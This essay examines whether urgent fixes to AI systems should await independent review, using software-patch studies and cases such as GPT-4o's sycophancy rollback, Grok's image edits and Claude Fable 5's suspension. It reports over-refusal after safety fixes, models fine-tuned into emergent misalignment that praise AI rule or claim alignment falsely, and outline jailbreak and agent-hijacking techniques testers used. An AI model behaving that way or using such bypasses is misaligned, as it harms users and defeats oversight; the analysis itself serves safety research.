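A partial repair makes a fault rarer and harder to detect, so a clean run is much weaker evidence that the fault has gone. A developer that reuses its beliefs from before the fix will instead conclude that the fault has almost certainly gone, since a fault as common as the old one would have shown up about ten times. The estimate in the first column is nearly 800 times too optimistic, even though the fixed system is at least as good as the old one.

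Developers should treat past experience as evidence about the parts of a system that haven't changed, and test the changed part as if it were new. Changing a classifier's threshold doesn't change its scores, so the developer can use old scores to work out what the new threshold would have blocked. Retraining the classifier does change the scores, so the developer has to collect them again. After fine-tuning the main model, the developer can rely on very little of the old record without new tests. After a true rollback, nearly all of the old record applies if the prompt, tools and users are also much the same, because it was collected on the version being restored.

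### What cannot be undone

The programmers' objection depends on being able to reverse a change, and some releases can't be reversed. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. If the company later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. People who were exploiting the fault have a reason to keep the old one. Aviation regulators could ground every A320 with the wrong software because they knew who operated the aircraft, but nobody has a list of everyone who has copied a model's weights.

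If an urgent fix to published weights turns out to be faulty, it stays in circulation, just as the original weights do. The argument for independent review before release is therefore much stronger for published weights than for a model on the developer's own servers. Waiting also does less harm, since a fix that users have to download and install won't protect most of them within hours.

AI agents create a similar problem even when the developer hosts them. Steve McGhee, one of The Prodcast's hosts, used the example of an engineer who wants a model's help with code but doesn't want it to delete the files that keep a live service running. Restoring the previous version of the model wouldn't bring those files back or recall an email or payment that an agent had sent. When an urgent fix changes what an agent does, the developer could require human approval for deletions, payments and messages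 during the first days, so that fewer of the agent's mistakes would be irreversible while reviewers examine the fix.

Rollback also comes too late for people who have already encountered the fault. Airlines could load L103+ in three hours, but 22 people had already been hurt on the JetBlue flight. Although a staged release exposes fewer people to a bad fix, the ten cases in a million are still ten people, few of whom will know they were part of a test. A developer can begin with employees who have agreed to go first, but few of them will use a chatbot the way a teenager in crisis does. A lack of problems among employees is therefore poor evidence that the fix is safe for such a teenager.

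## How often urgent fixes fail or cause new faults

Whether to wait for a review depends partly on how likely the fix is to go wrong. The worked examples so far used invented figures of 5% or 15% for the chance of a serious new fault. Nobody seems to have published a measured rate for fixes to AI systems. The available evidence includes measured rates for ordinary software, experiments on what retraining does to a model, and a few public cases in which a developer changed a system quickly and outsiders saw the result.

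A fix may not work, leaving people exposed to the fault while the developer believes they are safe. It may work but break something else. It may also block legitimate use, which is a particular risk with AI because so many fixes make the system refuse more. Anthropic knowingly accepted some false alarms of this kind when it brought back Claude Fable 5.

If a fix doesn't work, as with the Therac-25's switch repair, delaying it for review does less harm than the developer thinks. The other two failures increase the harm from skipping the review.

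### Faulty fixes in ordinary software

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined samples of fixes for bugs that were still present after release in four operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system that had been in development for 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes, depending on the system, were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other, 39% were incorrect. The timing fault in the Therac-25 was a concurrency bug.

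*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post summarising the study, adds that almost half of the mistakes were serious enough to cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. It puts much of the blame on tight deadlines, which leave programmers little time to consider side effects and testers little time to look for them. It also blames narrow attention, since programmers concentrate on the bug in front of them, often without checking whether the same bug occurs elsewhere, and testers check only that the fix works.

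Yin and colleagues also found that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from programmers who had never worked on the files involved. According to the blog post, this means unfamiliarity makes mistakes more likely. That is plausible, but showing it would require knowing what share of the correct fixes these programmers wrote. If that share was also 27%, they were no more likely than other programmers to write an incorrect fix.

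Security patches are closer to urgent fixes, because attackers may already know about the hole. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected patches for 3,094 publicly listed vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They then searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the original patch. In all, 682 vulnerabilities (22%) had taken more than one change to fix. (The match with the number of projects is a coincidence.)

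In 242 of those cases, the programmers made all the changes within 24 hours, and Li and Paxson assumed that they had delivered one good fix in pieces. They picked 50 of the other 440 at random and examined them by hand. In 26, the first patch hadn't fully fixed the vulnerability, and in 17, a patch had introduced a new error. Four had both problems.

Extending these results to the whole collection, Li and Paxson estimate that about 7% of security fixes are incomplete and about 5% cause new errors. By the same arithmetic, about 11% have at least one of these problems. Because the sample was only 50 cases, the true share could be about 5% to 9% for incomplete fixes and about 3% to 7% for fixes that cause new errors.

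Programmers typically took half a year to finish an incomplete patch, but only about a month to correct one that had broken something. This is probably because users complain when a program stops working, while the people who notice a remaining vulnerability may be the ones exploiting it. An AI developer should expect the same after patching a jailbreak, and so can't treat a week without complaints as evidence that the fix worked.

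The 24-hour assumption makes the figures less useful for emergencies. If a team released a bad patch at noon and corrected it by evening, Li and Paxson would have counted the two as one good fix. They also think their figures are too low because they could find a later correction only if its author had mentioned the original patch or the vulnerability.

Other estimates are similar. Li and Paxson cite a study of three Java projects in which 9% of bug fixes were bad. The blog post quotes the software researcher Capers Jones, who estimated that roughly 7% of repairs add a new defect, and more than 20% do in some very complex and badly structured programs. The rates therefore run from about 5% to 25%, depending on the software and on what people count as a faulty fix.

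None of these rates is for AI fixes. Programmers can usually agree afterwards that a line of code was wrong, but faults in AI fixes can be harder to agree on. If a new line in a system prompt cuts harmful answers from 4% to 1% but raises wrongful refusals from 2% to 3%, people may disagree about whether the fix is faulty, depending on how much they mind the refusals. AI developers also publish nothing like the public list of vulnerabilities that Li and Paxson started from, so outsiders can't count the fixes or how many of them failed.

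The figures also don't isolate the effect of haste, because none of these studies compared hurried fixes with unhurried ones. Only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities in Li and Paxson's collection were public before a patch existed, so most of the programmers probably weren't rushing to beat attackers who had read about the flaw.

The reasons fixes fail may apply to AI better than the percentages do. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) lists three common reasons: the programmer is misled by how the crash looks, overlooks similar parts of the program, or makes a new mistake in its logic. It also describes a search for places that still needed a known fix, which found two more cases. A reviewer of an AI fix could do a similar search, because one chatbot may run in an app, on a website and inside other companies' products,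 each with its own prompt and filters.

### What a new prompt or a fine-tune does to refusals

The experiment closest to a real urgent fix is in *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026). *PsychoSafe* tested two ways to make Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-27B refuse dangerous requests more supportively, for example by referring a suicidal user to a helpline instead of just saying no. The first was a long system prompt describing how to do this. The second was fine-tuning the model on about 7,000 requests concerning suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence, each paired with a supportive refusal.

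They then ran XSTest, a public test of 250 harmless requests that look alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and 200 unsafe requests with similar wording. The figures below are numbers of requests, converted from the percentages they reported.

| Version | Harmless requests refused (of 250) | Unsafe requests refused (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33 | 118 |
| With the new system prompt | 60 | 157 |
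| After the fine-tune | 9 | 34 |

The prompt made the model safer but nearly doubled the number of harmless requests refused, even though the prompt included an instruction to treat educational questions as ordinary ones. A developer that adds a warning against over-refusal to an urgent fix therefore still has to test whether the model refuses harmless requests.

After the fine-tune, the model refused practically all new requests about the five subjects, as intended. But on XSTest it refused 34 unsafe requests, compared with 118 before. Barmina and colleagues think the model had learned to refuse within the five subjects and treated most other unsafe requests as outside them.

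A reviewer who ran only SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests covering 44 kinds of risk, would have missed this problem. The original model complied with 17% of those requests and the fine-tuned one with none. Part of the disagreement between the two tests may come from the scoring, since a different AI model scored each one, but a reviewer would still want to know about the disagreement before release.

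The fine-tune also damaged answers within its own subjects. The model answered some factual questions as if they were personal crises, and treated some victims and witnesses as if they were planning a crime. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 84% to 80%. Barmina and colleagues had no deadline or customers, but a developer in an emergency could easily make either change and would probably check it less thoroughly.

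In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it refuse harmless ones too. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples plus 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests. But all three refused more than 20% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and one refused 66% of those in a harder test called OR-Bench.

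Their explanation is that training on one request changes the answers to similar ones. If *x* is a harmful request in the training data and *x*′ is some other request, the chance that the model refuses *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to their similarity:

Δ*P*(refuse | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*).

*K* measures how much adjusting the model's weights for one request changes its answer to another. Lu and colleagues found that *K* between harmful requests and harmless ones that looked alarming stayed high throughout training. Training the model to refuse to help someone kill a person also made it somewhat more likely to refuse to help someone close a program.

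They then added an earlier training stage that taught the models to tell the two kinds of request apart. The model that had refused 66% of the OR-Bench requests then refused 29%, with almost no loss of safety. Another model's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 56% to 51%, so fixing one side effect may have caused another.

Lu and colleagues' experiment is less like an urgent fix than Barmina and colleagues' is, because it started with models that hadn't yet had this kind of safety training. A deployed model has already learned to refuse many things, so training it on another thousand refusals might change it less.

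### When narrow training changes everything else

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its behaviour on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, and on a selected set of eight, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. They discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

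Later researchers found the same effect with other kinds of bad training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on wrong advice in several subjects. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. This is worrying because subtle errors are the ones a hurried team is most likely to miss.

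In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and another model judged about 45% of the answers misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, roughly 295, produced about the same result.

Deleting some of the bad examples helped little. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of them that contributed most to the misalignment and retrained the model, the share of misaligned answers fell only to 40%. Removing the 20% that an ordinary safety filter rated most harmful made no significant difference. A developer that finds bad examples in the data behind an urgent fix would do better to discard the fine-tuned model than to delete the worst examples and retrain.

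These experiments don't resemble a real fix, because no developer would deliberately fix a chatbot by training it on bad advice. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless versions of the same data had no comparable effect. The danger is that bad examples get into the data by mistake. For example, a team might use another model to write thousands of training examples overnight and have time to read only a few. But the 295 bad examples in the experiment were all of its training data, so it doesn't show what they would do among thousands of good ones.

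Li and colleagues argue that the spread of bad behaviour is more predictable than it first seemed. Before any fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal activity on 822 questions with its activity on the training examples. The closer a question was to the training examples, the more harmful the answers to it tended to become after fine-tuning, with an average correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. The format of the data also mattered, and bad advice did about half as much damage when they rewrote it as code.

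Reviewers with access to the model could use this to decide what to test first. They couldn't safely skip the distant questions, because the correlation has many exceptions. Asking the model whether it is still safe wouldn't be enough either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned another Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned AI systems.

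### OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update

Public cases show how people discover that a change has gone wrong, but they don't show how often changes fail, because newspapers rarely report fixes that work. Suppose developers make 200 urgent fixes in a year and 20 fail. If journalists report five of the failures and one of the successes, five of the six reported fixes (83%) are failures, although the true failure rate is 10%.

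OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a routine release, although it is often cited as a warning about hurried fixes. The urgent fixes were the prompt edit and the rollback that followed, and both seem to have worked. OpenAI doesn't mention an outside check of either in its account.

Nobody stopped the update. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no one flagged it during hands-on testing, and the expert testers who had doubts were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Users found the problem within days and posted examples online.

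OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. These reforms improve OpenAI's own checks but don't give anyone outside the company the power to delay a release.

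Withdrawing a model can fail the people who rely on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some who objected had grown attached to its warmth, a quality close to the one OpenAI had tried to reduce. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### xAI's restrictions on Grok's image editing

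In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company xAI, to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

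On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then generate images there, but subscribers could still make the same kinds of images as before. The change also cut off non-paying users who had used the feature harmlessly. Anyone could still use the separate Grok app and website.

On 14 January, X announced a more specific fix. It had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users, and would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal. X didn't mention any outside check in the announcement.

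Within days of the fix, *The Guardian* reported that it had used the separate app to turn photographs of clothed women into sexualised videos and had posted the results on X. Nine Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with pictures of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person in the picture hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January.

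The fall from 82% to 67% is small enough to be due to chance, and nobody had made the same requests before the restrictions, so these figures can't show how much the fix achieved. Reuters did find that Grok's public account was producing far fewer such images than before. The restriction therefore seems to have worked where xAI applied it, but the same fault remained elsewhere.

X's fix to Grok had the same flaw as many Linux kernel patches, in which programmers fix the part where someone reported the fault and overlook similar parts. Finding the gap required only ordinary accounts and a few photographs, and no special expertise. A tester with a list of all the places where people could use Grok might have found it in an afternoon, before X announced that it had dealt with the problem.

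### Waymo's school-bus recall

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October.

The best evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district's buses carry cameras. By late November, the district had counted 19 times that school year when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped bus. Five of these were in November, after Waymo had told the district about changes to its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads during the hours when buses picked up and dropped off children, but Waymo declined.

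In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was new software, which Waymo said it had installed across the fleet by 17 November. In the United States, the manufacturer designs and tests the remedy for a recall, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards if it proves inadequate, so no regulator had to approve the software before Waymo installed it.

The district recorded more violations in December and January, bringing its total to more than 20. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Waymo replied that its cars safely dealt with thousands of school buses every week and that none of the incidents had involved a collision.

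Both sides could be right, because the software may well have reduced the violations without ending them. The district counted 19 in about three months before the recall and only a handful in the next two months, which included the Christmas holidays. But the cameras recorded only violations, and measuring the software's effect would also require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met in each period.

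The continued incidents are evidence that the fix was incomplete, but not that it caused new faults, such as unnecessary stops. An update that made cars stop for every parked bus would have ended the violations but also blocked traffic, which the bus cameras wouldn't have recorded as a fault.

The district asked for an interim restriction. Waymo and its passengers would have lost some morning and afternoon journeys, but children would have been protected whether or not the software worked. The case for restricting a system until someone independent has tested the next fix is much stronger when the developer has already announced a fix that didn't fully work.

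Waymo's failures became known because an outside organisation had cameras wherever failures were likely. Chatbots have no equivalent outside monitor, because their conversations are private. If a fix meant to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm works only half the time, the developer may be the only one able to see that.

### Deciding without a reliable rate

A developer can sometimes make the right choice without knowing the failure rate precisely. In the earlier example of a fault that harms 100 people a day, waiting five days for a review harmed 450 people. If a new fault introduced by the fix would harm 200 people a day, skipping the review harms 24 people on average when 5% of fixes contain such a fault, and 120 when 25% do. Those rates are the two ends of the range measured in ordinary software, and releasing first is better at both.

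If the new fault would harm 5,000 people a day, skipping the review harms 600 people on average at the low end and 3,000 at the high end, so the developer should wait either way. Releasing first is better only if the chance of such a fault is below about 4%. It could be that low, because the measured rates include minor faults. But in these examples the answer depends more on how bad a new fault could be than on how often fixes go wrong, so a developer with an hour to spare should probably use it to think about the worst the fix could do.

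Developers could also start measuring how often their own urgent fixes fail. They would need to record every urgent fix, including those that caused no trouble, and check each one a month later for all three kinds of failure. Each check would have to include trying again to reproduce the original fault and counting the harmless requests that the fix had blocked, because users would not report many of these failures.

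Even an honest record would take time to become useful. If a developer made 40 urgent fixes and four failed, its best estimate of the failure rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 24%. Several developers could narrow that range by pooling their records, provided they agreed beforehand on what counts as a failure. Otherwise, a company could make its fixes look safer than others' by counting a fix as a success even if it doubled wrongful refusals.

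## Whether independent review can be fast enough and finds faults

A developer that doesn't know how often its urgent fixes fail can still ask an outsider to look for faults in each one. This is useful only if outsiders find faults the developer missed before the delay does more harm than those faults would. In June 2026, US government researchers tested a hurried fix to Claude Fable 5 while the model was switched off for everyone.

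### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer guardrails. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and Fable 5's guardrails were meant to keep that ability from the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get round those guardrails. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

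Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a narrower one within days, while stress-testing the new model. They worded their requests so that Fable 5 identified weaknesses in software and, in one case, wrote code that exploited one.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

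Anthropic then trained a new classifier to recognise the technique, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the guardrails. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

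Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a fair and transparent process set out in law. It also tested eight other models, some older and weaker than Fable 5, and found that all could write the same exploit. A company source told Reuters that the weaknesses were already known and patched (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

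Officials blamed Anthropic for the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

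### What the tests of the new classifier show

The block rate matters because attackers can try again. If the classifier misses 1% of attempts, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If it misses 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the block rate as 99.9%, but Anthropic claims only "over 99%". It adds that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

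Checking a figure like this doesn't take long. A computer could make 300 attempts in an hour, and, as with a staged release, 300 attempts without a miss are good evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. But the published figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Finding out whether a slightly different technique would work takes much longer, because people have to invent the variations.

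Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't seem to have published its own account, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also attributes the verdict to Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had tested both the old and new guardrails, and their praise applied to both. The praise is therefore weak evidence that the fix improved anything, since Amazon's researchers had got round the old guardrails.

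Anthropic says the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but nobody has published how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints that the restored model was more restricted on coding tasks and wouldn't answer basic biology questions, but these complaints don't show how common the problem was. A published review could have reported how often harmless requests were blocked before and after the fix, which would have been more useful to customers than a general verdict.

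### How much of the 18 days was testing

Nobody has published the dates of CAISI's tests, so outsiders can only estimate roughly, from news reports, how much of the 18 days went to training the classifier, testing it and negotiating.

Technical work began at once. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day from 12 June, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which cites Reuters. A source told Axios that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, was able to go through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

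The two sides were also bargaining over matters that had little to do with the classifier. The Miami Herald reported that by 18 June they had begun drafting a joint framework for assessing risks. Thomas and colleagues report that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, his letter listed Anthropic's promises to look for security risks itself, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

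At least one official gave a reason for delay that no fix could have removed. On the day of the order, the official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. A day later, Axios' second *Scoop* (2026) reported that other agencies had decided Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency hadn't yet agreed. The controls stayed in place for three more days. Those two agencies may have been running their own tests, but the rest of the government had apparently finished testing.

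Training the classifier probably took much of the first two weeks, since Anthropic had needed several weeks to improve its biology classifier. Reviewers had no finished fix to delay until the new classifier was ready, so the case is poor evidence that an independent review takes 18 days. The review may have taken only a few days.

It isn't clear how much the test results influenced the department's decision. Shopifreaks, a newsletter summarising a report by WIRED, says the department cleared Fable 5 after CAISI judged the guardrails robust enough. But the withdrawal notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks" by the department's export control bureau. These are risks that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them.

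The 18-day suspension gave the public a block on one technique, an outside test of the guardrails and some promises about future models. Customers lost a tool they had only just started to use. Automated jobs stopped halfway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, some of them Chinese. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, argues that customers also learned from the suspension not to rely on American models for anything essential.

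Whether the suspension was worthwhile depends on how much harm the jailbreak could have done. If Anthropic is right that eight other models could write the same exploit, the suspension prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could have used one of those instead. If the jailbreak was a first step towards Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, as officials feared, 18 days without Fable 5 was a small loss by comparison. CyberScoop found nothing cutting-edge in the abilities that Amazon described, which supports Anthropic's view, although much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

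The order was also a poor match for the fault because it restricted people by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using the unfixed model. An interim restriction aimed at the fault might have sent every request about software security to Opus 4.8 and left the rest of Fable 5 running. That would have required a reliable way to recognise such requests, which was what had failed, but even a crude filter that blocked far too much would still have disrupted users less than losing the whole model.

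Reviewers can work quickly only if they know what counts as a pass. Kahn describes the government's approach as an almost completely ad hoc licensing regime, with officials apparently making up the rules as they went. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, also points to the lack of a consistent framework. If the government had said on 12 June that Fable 5 could return once it blocked 99% of attempts and CAISI found no serious variation in two days of trying, everyone would have known when the review was over.

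### Faults that outsiders found and developers fixed quickly

OpenAI described a faster arrangement in September 2025, in an account of its work with CAISI and AISI. CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser and other software on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. Under some conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker remotely control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

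CAISI's engineers first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then got past those defences by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

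AISI's part of the work lasted longer. From May 2025 it tested OpenAI's guardrails against biological misuse, first in ChatGPT Agent and later in GPT-5, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the software and to others by retraining classifiers or changing how it enforced its policies. AISI then tested the guardrails again.

Anthropic published a similar account that month. Government testers had got past one of its early classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the conversation. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic redesigned the guardrails to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that disguise. Outside proposals after the Therac-25 accidents also dealt with more than the single fault the manufacturer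 had in mind.

These accounts are good evidence that outsiders can find serious faults that developers have missed, but weaker evidence about reviewing a fix before release. The one business day covers only OpenAI's repair of the flaws, not CAISI's work to find or retest them, and OpenAI doesn't say that it waited for anyone's approval. Both companies also chose which successes to publish, and neither says how many faults the testers missed. People spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before launch without finding the technique that Amazon's researchers found within days.

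The arrangement was quick partly because the preparation was already done. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and already understood how the system fitted together. AISI had versions of the models without the usual refusals and could see the reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations, so it could tell why an attack had failed and adjust it. If a developer had to find testers, sign contracts and explain its system after an emergency began, a week could easily pass before anyone ran a test.

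Retesting is also quicker than searching for a new fault. Whoever reported the problem already has a working attack and can run it against the fixed version within hours. Developers could make this a standard step by sending every urgent fix for a fault reported by an outsider to whoever reported it. This would catch many incomplete fixes, such as X's first restrictions on Grok. It would rarely catch side effects. Someone who broke a guardrail is unlikely to check whether the fixed version now blocks questions about medicines, so somebody else has to run those tests.

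### The evidence against outside approval

The best-known evidence against making outsiders approve changes comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that surveys people who build and run software. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim presented its early results in *Accelerate* (2018), drawing on more than 23,000 survey responses collected over four years from over 2,000 organisations.

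The surveys asked how often a team released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how long the team needed to restore service after a failure, and what share of its changes failed. A change counted as failed if it degraded the service or needed repair afterwards. The surveys also asked who had to approve changes.

Forsgren, Humble and Kim found that teams that needed approval from outside the team, such as from a manager or a change advisory board, released less often and took longer to get changes to users. They also took longer to restore service, which matters most for urgent fixes. Their changes still failed about as often as other teams' changes. Forsgren, Humble and Kim concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process, and recommended review by a colleague on the same team, combined with automated tests.

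DORA's 2019 *State of DevOps* report similarly found that organisations with a heavyweight approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It found no evidence that such a process was associated with fewer failures. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved were more likely to be in the highest-performing group. Clear rules may therefore help even where some approval is required.

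These findings are a serious warning against having a committee approve every edit to a system prompt. But the surveys can't show that outside approval causes the delays or fails to prevent faults, because they compared different organisations without randomly assigning some to use it. A bank with old and fragile software may require approval because its changes are risky, and a company may add an approval step after a bad outage.

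Suppose, with invented figures, that 15% of changes at banks would fail without outside review and 10% fail with it. At companies with simpler software, 10% of changes fail without any review. If all the banks use review and none of the other companies do, both groups will have a 10% failure rate in a survey. Review would seem useless, although it prevents a third of the banks' failures.

The answers were also people's own estimates. DORA recruited participants partly by asking people to pass the survey on, so they weren't a random sample of the industry. In the 2019 results, the best three of the four groups all had a failure rate of "0–15%". A range that wide wouldn't show a difference between 5% and 10%, which would be very important to an AI developer.

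In DORA's measure of failure, a broken button counts the same as a disaster. Suppose 1,000 of every 10,000 changes fail and two of those failures are catastrophic. A review that prevented one of the two catastrophes and nothing else would reduce the failure rate from 10% to 9.99%, a difference too small for this kind of survey to detect. DORA's results are therefore evidence about everyday failures, but provide little evidence about the rare ones that are the main reason for reviewing a safety fix.

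"Outside approval" in the surveys also covers a much weaker check than those CAISI and AISI carried out. A change board may meet once a week and go through dozens of written requests. Its members are outside the team but usually inside the company, and few will have run the new software, so they are unlikely to find many faults. DORA didn't compare change boards with independent testers who had access to the system and could report within a day, so the surveys don't show whether a developer should use such testers.

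### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is far more rigorous than a weekly change meeting, yet it missed a fatal design change in the Boeing 737 MAX. The expert reviewers had plenty of time and legal power, but they didn't know about the change, which came late in the aircraft's development and wasn't prompted by an emergency.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which affected how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In its first form, MCAS activated only during unusual manoeuvres at high speed and could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

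In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, to low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. MCAS could activate repeatedly and relied on a single sensor for the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down again and again.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they hadn't. Boeing hadn't sent the FAA documents explaining it. An international panel of regulators had reached a similar conclusion the year before, finding that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. In a 2021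 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. (A jury later acquitted the only one of them to stand trial.)

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing began work on a software fix, and the FAA ordered airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The aircraft kept flying, and in March 2019, before the new software was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

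The US grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020. Boeing announced in May 2019 that it had finished the new MCAS software, so about 18 of the 20 months of grounding came after the first version of the fix was ready. If the FAA had accepted that version, airlines might have been flying the MAX again in the summer of 2019.

But the review found more faults. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator tested what would happen if a chip in the flight-control computer failed. They found that it could push the nose down and that pilots might take too long to recover. Boeing had to redesign the software so that the aircraft's two flight-control computers checked each other. The reviewers later dealt with wiring that ran too close together and with the training pilots would need. Part of the delay was therefore spent on further repairs.

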